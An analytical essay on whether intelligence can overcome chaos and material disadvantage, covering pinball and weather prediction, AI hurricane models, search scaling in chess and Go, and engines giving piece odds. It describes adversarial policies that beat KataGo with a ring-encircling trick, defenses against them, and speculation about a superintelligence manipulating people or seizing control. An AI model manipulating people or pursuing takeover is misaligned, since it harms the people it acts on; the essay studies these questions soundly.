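AI Impacts says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out knowing the ball's position more precisely than the diameter of an atom, because a more precise position would make its velocity less certain. This seems wrong for anything as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at a metre per second, the principle allows a position uncertainty as small as about $10^{-17}$ metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces. Vibrating atoms on the surfaces of the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner. But this hardly affects the argument, since even ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

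### What the calculation proves

The calculation proves that nobody, however intelligent, can launch a ball onto this table, leave it alone, and predict where it will be 30 bounces later. Heninger and Johnson accept that more general predictions may still be possible. For example, you can't predict the number after 50 steps of the doubling rule, but for almost every starting number you can predict that about half of the numbers in the sequence will be below 0.5. In some chaotic systems, even this kind of prediction is impossible because the averages also change unpredictably.

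AI Impacts also concludes that chaos limits how well anyone can play, since a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. This doesn't follow from the calculation, which assumes that nobody touches the ball after launch.

Heninger and Johnson also extrapolate when they claim that there are ceilings on how well anyone can predict the human brain's behavior. Their evidence is that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can behave chaotically, though each can also behave non-chaotically. They accept that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether uncertainty at the scale of atoms ever grows large enough to affect what a person does. They think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behavior inherently unpredictable, and "plausible" that some human abilities depend on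 it.

They add that a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people whose behavior it can't predict. That may be true of precise, long-term control, but the company that wants to buy the software firm doesn't need to predict the owner's exact thoughts. If it offers enough money, she will probably accept in almost any mood. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post points out that people already manipulate one another quite well without superhuman prediction.

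### Steering instead of predicting

AI Impacts itself says that professional pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers, and repeat. AI Impacts regards this as the exception that chaos forces on players, but several commenters think it refutes the post's conclusion. One of them quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. Even if that is an exaggeration, twelve bounces is clearly not the limit on how well a person can play.

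A player who can push the ball during play doesn't need a long prediction, even in the chaotic part of the table. Suppose she can see the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and push it a little after every bounce. Without the pushes, she couldn't predict its path beyond three or four bounces. But her uncertainty grows only to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when she looks again and corrects the path. If her pushes are accurate enough, she can keep the ball on course indefinitely.

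She does need a steady supply of information. Her uncertainty about the ball's position grows fivefold with each bounce, so she has to learn at least $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ bits about it per bounce to stop that uncertainty from growing. The data-rate theorem, proved by control engineers, is a general version of this result. She also has to know how the ball responds to a push, and she has to act before the error becomes too large to correct. A commenter observes that speed, good prediction and force can partly replace one another. For example, fusion reactors called tokamaks use magnetic fields to hold a turbulent cloud of hot gas in place, and their controllers are fairly simple but react very fast.

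Sensitive dependence can help a player who knows the state well, because it amplifies her pushes as well as her errors. Shifting the ball now by only $2/5^5$ centimetres, or about six thousandths of a millimetre, moves it by 2 centimetres after five bounces. But a player who knows the ball's position only to a tenth of a millimetre can't predict where it will be after five bounces, with or without the push, so she would change the outcome without knowing whether she had made it better or worse.

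Sometimes a player can remove the chaos without measuring anything. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* notes that rapid vibration will hold it upright, where its motion is predictable. The player has to understand how pendulums work but doesn't have to track this one's position.

The essay also quotes a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control", which he seems to have made about the weather. In October 1947 American researchers dropped dry ice into a hurricane that was moving out into the Atlantic, to try to influence it. The storm turned around and hit Georgia. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who worked on the project, believed that the dry ice had turned it, but later analysts found signs that it had begun to turn beforehand. The researchers couldn't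 steer the storm, or tell whether they had changed its path, without a forecast good enough to show what it would have done anyway.

In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, one commenter claims that someone who knows the state of a chaotic system can steer it "with arbitrarily weak influence". Another replies that this works only with continued intervention, and that other agents who are watching the same system and reacting faster can cancel a small push without being very intelligent. This is a real difficulty for a superintelligence that tries to nudge a market or a government, because the people in it, unlike a pinball, respond to what the superintelligence does.

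### Hurricane forecasts

Weather offers the best evidence on the limits of prediction, because forecasters have recorded their errors for decades and repeatedly estimated how much they could improve. The average error in the US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position fell from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to about 100 in 2016. But progress seemed to have slowed, and Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), two of the center's forecasters, suggested in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* that forecasts were near the limit or had already reached it.

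Landsea and Cangialosi based this partly on an estimate that small errors in a storm's track double about every 40 hours. If the error in 12-hour forecasts can't get much smaller, that doubling rate gives a minimum error for longer forecasts. Errors were still slightly above this minimum, and they calculated that forecasters might reach it within five seasons at the earlier rate of improvement. They cautioned that five years of data were too few for a statistical test.

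The errors continued to fall. *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) shows that the center's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024. In 2025 the average Atlantic error was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. Doubling the 12-hour error every 40 hours gives about 130 nautical miles at five days, so by Landsea and Cangialosi's method the five-day forecasts could still improve somewhat.

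That was also the first season in which the center used AI models in its daily work. These models learn patterns from decades of past weather, while older models calculate the weather from the equations of physics. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model did slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the model did very well from two to five days ahead.

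DeepMind's hurricane model extended its lead in 2026. Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6, its track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones, and a method that combines and corrects several models did best. Meszaros (2026) recounts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, DeepMind's model correctly forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while older models first forecast it in southeastern Louisiana.

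Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarizes a paper in Nature that tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. If errors double every 40 hours, an extra day of warning is equivalent to cutting errors by about a third at any given range. The older models had forecast the same storms, so better weather instruments can't explain the improvement. At least a third of the older models' error at three days therefore came from the forecasters' methods rather than from the atmosphere or the measurements.

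The model also uses a much coarser grid than older hurricane models, with squares 28 kilometres wide. Experts had thought that predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, and DeepMind says nobody fully understands why its model does so well without it.

Human forecasters still provide consistency, which these scores don't measure. The AI model's forecast for Hurricane Lowell in September jumped back and forth before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved east gradually. Lowry explains that the hurricane center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP story, Dan Brown of the center pointed out that the AI models learned from data that physics-based models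 helped produce.

### The two-week limit

The traditional limit on forecasting everyday weather is about two weeks. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolated a limit from this. Three years later Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason to expect a limit. He argued that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so an error in the position of a cloud doubles much sooner than one in the position of a storm, and then spreads to larger scales.

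This makes the problem worse than in pinball, where every improvement in precision buys the same number of bounces. Suppose that each halving of the smallest scale you can measure buys only 63% as much extra time as the previous one, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. The total is then

$$1+0.63+0.63^2+\dots\approx2.7$$

times what the first halving bought, however many more you pay for. So if Lorenz was right, even a perfect model and almost perfect measurements would give a finite horizon.

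*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges this limit. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, another AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting data to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such data, and they reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%. For a subset of cases, they made the adjustments over a longer period, and those forecasts were usefully accurate for 27.5 days and better than chance for 33.

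Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting data. GraphCast is itself chaotic, and small pushes can direct a chaotic system whose state is known. Their method may therefore have steered the model toward the right answer instead of finding the true state of the atmosphere. When they gave the adjusted data to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by only 21% at four days, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment evidently compensated for GraphCast's faults.

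The result is still some evidence against a strict two-week limit. The adjustable starting data contained only 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather they had to match, so Vonich and Hakim couldn't simply have encoded that weather in them. But the result doesn't show how far ahead anyone could forecast without hindsight.

A follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), shows how hard it is to tell whether a forecast error comes from the starting data or the model. Adjusting only the model improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting only the starting data. When Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting data only if it helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the difference between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Requiring several models to agree may therefore help separate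 bad measurements from bad models.

AI weather models also don't show the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that this is a large part of why they forecast so well. The models' training data leave out small, fast events such as individual gusts, so the models learn how those events usually affect the larger weather without following each one. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time was skillful for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time was skillful for only 2.0 days and showed error growth much more like Lorenz's.

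The hourly version also has 24 times as many chances to introduce its own errors, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified system of 264 variables. A model trained on all of them predicted the large-scale variables about seven times worse than a model trained on only the large-scale variables at longer intervals.

Earlier experts badly underestimated what a forecaster could learn from past weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that forecasting from past weather would require about $10^{30}$ years of records, but current models train on about 40 years. The estimate was reasonable for a forecaster who needs to find a past day that closely matches today across half the globe, but forecasters can use other methods.

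However, the atmosphere still has a butterfly effect even if a model lacks one, and no one has yet made reliable day-by-day forecasts a month ahead in real time. We know the pinball limit much better than the weather limit because the factor of five comes from the shape of the table, whereas estimates of how fast errors grow in the atmosphere come mostly from forecasters' own models. Those estimates can change as the models improve, and more recent ones have put the limit at 15 days, 17 days or more than 20. Part of the old two-week limit was clearly due to the forecaster, but nobody can yet say how much.

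Forecasters can also avoid the chaotic part, as pinball professionals do. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) note in *S2S-JEPA* that AI models get much worse beyond two weeks, largely because they have learned to predict fine details that nobody can predict that far ahead. Their own model forecasts only the slowly changing parts of the weather, and it beats the leading European physics-based system on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer can't use it to find out whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, but it may help her decide when to plant.

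## How much more search buys in chess and Go

A player loses at chess or Go from an even position only because their search is limited. Researchers can change how much a program searches and measure the effect, which they can't easily do with a person.

### An 800-point gap

By the Elo formula, a player who is $d$ points ahead of an opponent has an expected score $E$ that satisfies

$$\frac{E}{1-E}=10^{d/400}.$$

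Every 400-point gap in Elo rating multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. With a gap of 800 points, the ratio is 100 to 1, so the stronger player can expect to score about 99 points in 100 games.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* rates Stockfish, the best chess program, at 3700. That is 818 points above the human record of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. With a gap that size, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 100 games, almost certainly from two draws.

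Nobody knows the rating gap between people and programs precisely, because each group gets its ratings from games among its own members. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 200 points to every program's rating wouldn't change any prediction about games between programs. Only games between people and programs can connect the two scales, and hardly anybody plays serious ones now. Even a long match would leave a lot of doubt. If a champion drew two games out of 100 and lost the rest, the formula would imply a gap of about 800 points, but one draw would imply 920, four would imply 680, and no finite gap would fit if he lost every game.

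People no longer compete with the top Go programs on even terms either, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026), but he had a two-stone head start and more time to think.

### Strength and computing power

The clearest measurements of how computing power improves play come from games small enough for a computer to play perfectly. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and had saved versions of them play about 700 million games. Between almost random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in the computing power used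 for training added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two thirds of their games.

Jones compares this with a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If A draws $a$ numbers and B draws $b$, each of the $a+b$ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins with probability

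$$\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{1}{1+b/a}.$$

This is the Elo formula with 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, close to the 500 that Jones measured. He acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence. But if playing well mostly means coming up with the best idea, we would expect returns like these, because the thousandth idea has only a one in a thousand chance of being the best so far.

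Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that a program had learned a key insight. He found none, though he warns that Hex's simple rules may be the reason. Training and search during play could replace each other. A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, two games about making lines. The pattern looks less like diminishing returns when measured by Bradley-Terry strength, the scale used in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). A player with rating $R$ has strength $\gamma=10^{R/400}$, and its chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. At Jones's rate, $\gamma$ is proportional to $C^{1.25}$, where $C$ is computing power,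 so strength grows slightly faster than computing power.

Programmers can compare chess programs at different search depths, but not with perfect play from the opening. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had copies of his program Belle play each other while searching different numbers of half-moves ahead. The fifth half-move added more than 300 rating points and the ninth only about 120, although each one multiplied the number of positions to search several times. Chess programs have also improved through better methods, not just faster computers. The Stockfish project reports that version 17, released in 2024, needs at most a sixth of the time to analyze a position as well as version 14, released three years earlier.

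### Draws and the ceiling of chess

Jones's programs stopped improving once they played perfectly. Chess programs also seem to be approaching a limit, and the best sign is how often they draw.

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, a player can lose only by making a mistake, and the share of draws should rise as programs make fewer mistakes. In a match of 1,000 games that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 times and drew the other 839. It scored 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 rating points. Programs have improved a lot since, and the best ones now draw almost every long game from the ordinary starting position. Organizers of computer tournaments therefore choose openings that favor one side, and have each program play both sides of each opening. The Stockfish project reports that version 17.1 gained up to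 20 rating points over its predecessor and won nearly twice as many of these pairs of games as it lost.

Draws also limit how high a rating can go. If a program draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player averages 0.55 points per game, so its rating is only about 35 points higher than the program's.

Computer scientist Ed Felten estimated the highest possible chess rating in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Suppose a program makes a mistake in 1% of positions and a game lasts 50 moves. The program makes one mistake every two games on average, so it must play at least half its games perfectly. If it draws those and loses the others, it scores 25% against a perfect player, which puts its rating about 190 points lower. Using Ken Regan's research on the error rates of real programs, Felten estimated that a perfect player would be rated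 about 3600. At the time, Stockfish was rated about 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps 3500. He expected ratings to level off within a few years.

Stockfish's rating of 3700 doesn't necessarily refute this, because ratings from different lists aren't comparable, and programs can keep gaining points from lopsided openings after they have stopped beating each other from the normal starting position. However, the draws are weaker evidence of near-perfect play than they appear. Two programs with the same blind spot will never exploit it against each other, so they could draw every game and still lose to an opponent that did exploit it.

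### Felten's argument from chess

Felten was interested in what chess might imply about an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design better machines, and that this would unquestionably lead to such an explosion. In an earlier post for Princeton CITP, Felten showed that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computer speed and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. He found it very plausible that designing machines works the same way, though he did not claim to know. If a machine of intelligence $I$ improves at a rate proportional to $\log I$, then after a long time $T$ its intelligence has grown roughly as $T\log T$, barely faster than a straight line.

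Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in underlying strength. Felten agreed that either scale can be converted into the other and that both give the same predictions about games. He defended Elo as the natural choice because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One reader replied that we can only rank players, so any number we give them is arbitrary, and Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess.

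The choice of scale doesn't affect who wins. Felten put the historical gain at about 50 points a year. If a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, its expected score rises like this:

| Years | Lead in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 400 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 600 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 800 | 0.99 |

The best human players are close to a fixed opponent, since the record human chess rating rose by only 31 Elo points between Garry Kasparov's peak in 1999 and Carlsen's in 2014. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, a lead of 800 points would require about 40 times the opponent's computing power. By comparison, Felten estimates that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades.

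Logarithmic returns are a reason to doubt that machines will improve explosively, but they don't imply that people will keep up. Even $T\log T$ has no upper limit. An opponent who doesn't improve has almost no chance against a program that has improved at a steady rate for a couple of decades, if the game leaves enough room for better play and skill decides the result.

### Superhuman but imperfect

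A program can be far better than every person and still make a lot of mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes how Romein and Bal compared the two top programs for Awari, a traditional African board game, with a database of perfect play. Experts had assumed that both programs were almost perfect, but the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

Go programs are probably further from perfection than chess programs. KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that even the small 9 by 9 board is far too complicated to solve. When he set KataGo to analyze it, the program kept changing its evaluations and refuting its own moves. He then spent months training a version for that board alone. In many variations, that version still gives one side a 70% chance of winning, although each position has a definite result under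 perfect play. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the evaluations of most main lines have held since 2024, but those of some side variations have swung widely with more analysis.

Stockfish even misjudges some positions that beginners judge correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* shows one in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but a blocked position leaves them with nothing to attack. Black can move the king back and forth forever, as long as he never captures a rook that White offers. Chess players call this a fortress. A person sees that White can't get through and that the game is therefore a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White, because it relies on searching ahead and the search finds no draw. Its evaluation changes only when somebody plays enough moves for the search to reach the 50-move rule, which lets a player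 claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on a neural network, does no better on these positions.

More search would eventually correct the verdict, but the beginner doesn't need it because she has noticed something that stays true whatever White does. Similarly, a player who knows Bouton's rule for Nim doesn't have to work through the moves. A commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it makes the program stronger in test games, and that fortresses are so rare that detecting them hasn't been worth the extra complexity. He thinks somebody could fairly easily build a version that recognizes fortresses but plays slightly worse overall.

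### Simple strategies that beat top Go programs

KataGo had a much more serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as AlphaZero did, and learned only from its own side's moves. It could also consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

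The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It lets KataGo encircle a small group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

Wu suspects that the networks rely on patterns that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for rings. Go players use the points around a group's empty spaces as a rough guide to whether it is safe from capture, but this rule of thumb fails when the group loops back on itself to form a ring. Rings are so rare that KataGo had seen few of them in training. They can fool people at first too, but most people understand them after a few examples.

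More search helped KataGo surprisingly little against the adversary. KataGo is superhuman when it examines about 64 positions per move, yet the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues point out that this cycle fits poorly with Czarnecki's spinning-top model of games, in which such cycles become less common at higher levels of skill.

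Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small fraction of its practice games from handmade positions that contained rings. The second was to alternate nine times between training a new adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The third was to build a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness.

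| Defense | Adversary's share of wins | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defenses usually worked against adversaries researchers already knew about. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to its earlier attackers. But each defended program lost often to an adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained afterwards, and these new adversaries usually won with a new variation on the ring. The transformer program was a weaker player that had to search about 32,768 positions per move to reach the level of top professionals, so its row is not a fair comparison with the other two.

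More search did reduce the damage in some cases. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* reports that one adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, adds that the adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It induced KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a situation where a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

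Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because he has kept adding examples. He still considers the research problem unsolved, since there are too many possible combinations to cover by hand. In summer 2026 the KataGo project released stronger networks based on transformers, according to AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games. The experiment with the vision transformer suggests that the new design may not remove the weakness by itself.

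### Dominance without perfection

Yudkowsky's second premise was that we can't spot the stronger player's mistakes when the gap in skill is large enough. Fortresses and rings are exceptions. An amateur who knows about them can predict where a vastly stronger program will go wrong, so the program is not instrumentally efficient relative to her in those positions.

Knowing about an opponent's mistake is only useful if you can bring about the position in which it happens. A person who reaches a fortress against Stockfish can draw, but Stockfish rarely allows one. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* concludes that an AI could likewise fail at some tasks that people find easy and still defeat us in a fight for control of the future. This is a good reason not to take comfort in an AI's silly errors. In Go, however, the attackers could exploit KataGo's weakness in nearly every game, so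 we can't assume that a superhuman player's weaknesses are harmless to it.

The attackers had advantages that people would probably lack against a hostile superintelligence. They could practise against an exact copy that never learned from its defeats, and KataGo could only place stones or pass. People would have some of these advantages over an AI that they had built and could still copy and test. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't fix such weaknesses in a program that plays far above human level in a game with fixed rules, they will probably find it even harder to make AI dependable in the open-ended real world.

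None of this shows how much room there is to improve on human performance in other tasks. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* points out that computers don't beat us at chess by nearly as much as they do at multiplication, and suggests that chess partly suits our brains because it depends on recognizing complex patterns. Even board size matters. Jones found that perfect play in Hex takes about seven times as much computing power for each step up in board size, so a 9 by 9 board needs roughly 2,400 times as much as a 5 by 5 one. Since four extra rows can make that much difference under the same rules, an 800-point lead at chess is very weak evidence of how much better a machine could be at selling a software firm.

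## Chess matches in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces

Stockfish and KataGo beat people from even starting positions. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people might start with nearly all the factories, money and weapons, so it also matters how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. Chess offers a way to measure this. When two players of very different strength want a close game, the stronger one can give odds by starting without one or more pieces. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Not counting the king, a full set is worth 39 points, and a set without the queen 30.

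### Positions that no intelligence can win

Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective that intelligence doesn't help in a position that can't be won. He supposes that someone builds a machine 100 times smarter than a person at every kind of problem, and argues that it would still lose at chess if it started with only a king and pawns. He also considers StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. He assumes the machine would win easily from an equal start. But he thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late, because thinking 100 times faster than they do wouldn't make its side of the game run any faster.

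Hoel then describes a game called "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent has to conquer every nation without dying. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which the machine starts with a single drone and human players' bases already cover the map. He believes no strategy could win consistently, and asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't even predict next week's weather.

One reader replied that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast. Hoel is clearly right that some positions are hopeless. But a king and pawns against a full set of pieces is an extreme case, the 30-second delay is a guess, and he doesn't establish how large a disadvantage must be before a position is hopeless.

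### An amateur with an extra queen

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, looked for the dividing line by playing Stockfish himself. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and that of Stockfish 14 at 3549, so the Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. With extra pieces he did much better:

| Stockfish plays without | Games | titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
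|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 90% | 3930 |
| Two bishops | 4 | about 50% | 3550 |
| A rook | about 50 | about 2% | 2870 |

The last column treats the win rate as an expected score and gives the rating a player would need to do equally well against Stockfish with no handicap. By this measure, the extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him. He also played a few games in which Stockfish lacked only a knight, and lost them all.

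He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen, he started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Once both sides had traded all their knights and bishops, he had 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was harder to use because a rook stays locked in the corner during the opening. Until he could bring it out, he was in effect playing Stockfish without an advantage, and by then he had usually lost most of his lead.

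Extra pieces are also worth less to players who can't keep them. titotal quotes an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away anyway. This is why titotal's father could play without a queen and still beat him when titotal was a child.

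Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster, who can't expect to win. titotal replies that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster or Stockfish. He argues that however intelligent an AI is, some imbalance of resources is too large for it to overcome. He admits that we can learn very little from his games about how large. Having 30% more people would not be nearly enough, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered. He also says a human grandmaster might have done better than Stockfish when starting without a rook, by choosing traps that an amateur was likely to miss.

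### Engines trained to give odds

As that last remark suggests, the experiment has a weakness, because Stockfish's developers tune it to win normal games and it chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies. The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) took a different approach. They first added a setting called "contempt". The grandmaster Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that a user can set Leela to treat its opponent as, for example, 400 points weaker, and it will then look for suitably sharp openings. Next, the developers trained special networks on games at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human players, as described in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

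Members of a Dutch chess club laughed when they heard about a version of Leela that plays without its queen. Most of them were rated 2200 or higher, about 1,100 points above titotal. They took turns playing it at blitz and bullet, in which each player has a few minutes or less. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, one of them recalls that they lost the first three games.

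Some of the world's best players have also tried. Kaufman runs these versions of Leela on his home computers and has reported most of the results.

| Opponent | Leela plays without | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9½–4½ |
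| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | A queen (Xiong lacked a knight) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, won his first game against Leela at knight odds, then drew two and lost thirteen. That was still better than other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win, according to Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. By contrast, titotal had found a report of a grandmaster who won 80% of his games at knight odds against Komodo, an older engine. Nakamura later played Leela at rook odds, winning two games, drawing five and losing seven. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. Leela had faster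 hardware by then, though Kaufman thinks this helped only a little. Nakamura had also drawn a bullet match at queen odds.

In Jerusalem the human players had far more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It performed like a player rated 2321, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Twelve of the 17 human players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings suggest.

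Winning with the extra rook required almost perfect play. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody who beat Leela scored below 97%, while some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. The five human wins came from simplifying into winning endgames, which was also titotal's strategy.

Leela Chess Zero also concludes that the usual point values are right for endgames but wrong for the start of a game. At the start, if the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1 point, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. These values fit titotal's results much better than the usual ones, because they make two bishops worth about 3 points more than a rook instead of only 1.

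The 2026 matches were part of a public challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela, which gave up its queen in return for a knight. At first the players had three minutes and no extra time per move, and Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong opponents. After Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, Xiong won the prize, despite a losing record on his first day. The only other player to come close was International Master Felix Xie, who lost 25–32. Leela's losses generally took more than 70 moves. It had no network trained for this handicap and used one made for rook odds, so it could probably have done better.

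### Setting problems in a lost position

Every chess position has a fixed result under perfect play, but as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out, neither people nor engines can work out that result for most positions. Nobody has proved that a player who starts without a queen loses to perfect play, though this is almost certainly true. To win an actual game, the player with the extra queen still has to find moves that win.

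Let a win for the engine count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When it is the opponent's turn, an engine that assumes perfect replies values a position $s$ at $v(s)$, while one that models a fallible opponent values it at $u(s)$:

$$v(s)=\min_r v(s_r),\qquad u(s)=\sum_r q(r)\,u(s_r).$$

Here $r$ ranges over the opponent's possible replies, $s_r$ is the position after reply $r$, and $q(r)$ is the probability that the opponent chooses $r$.

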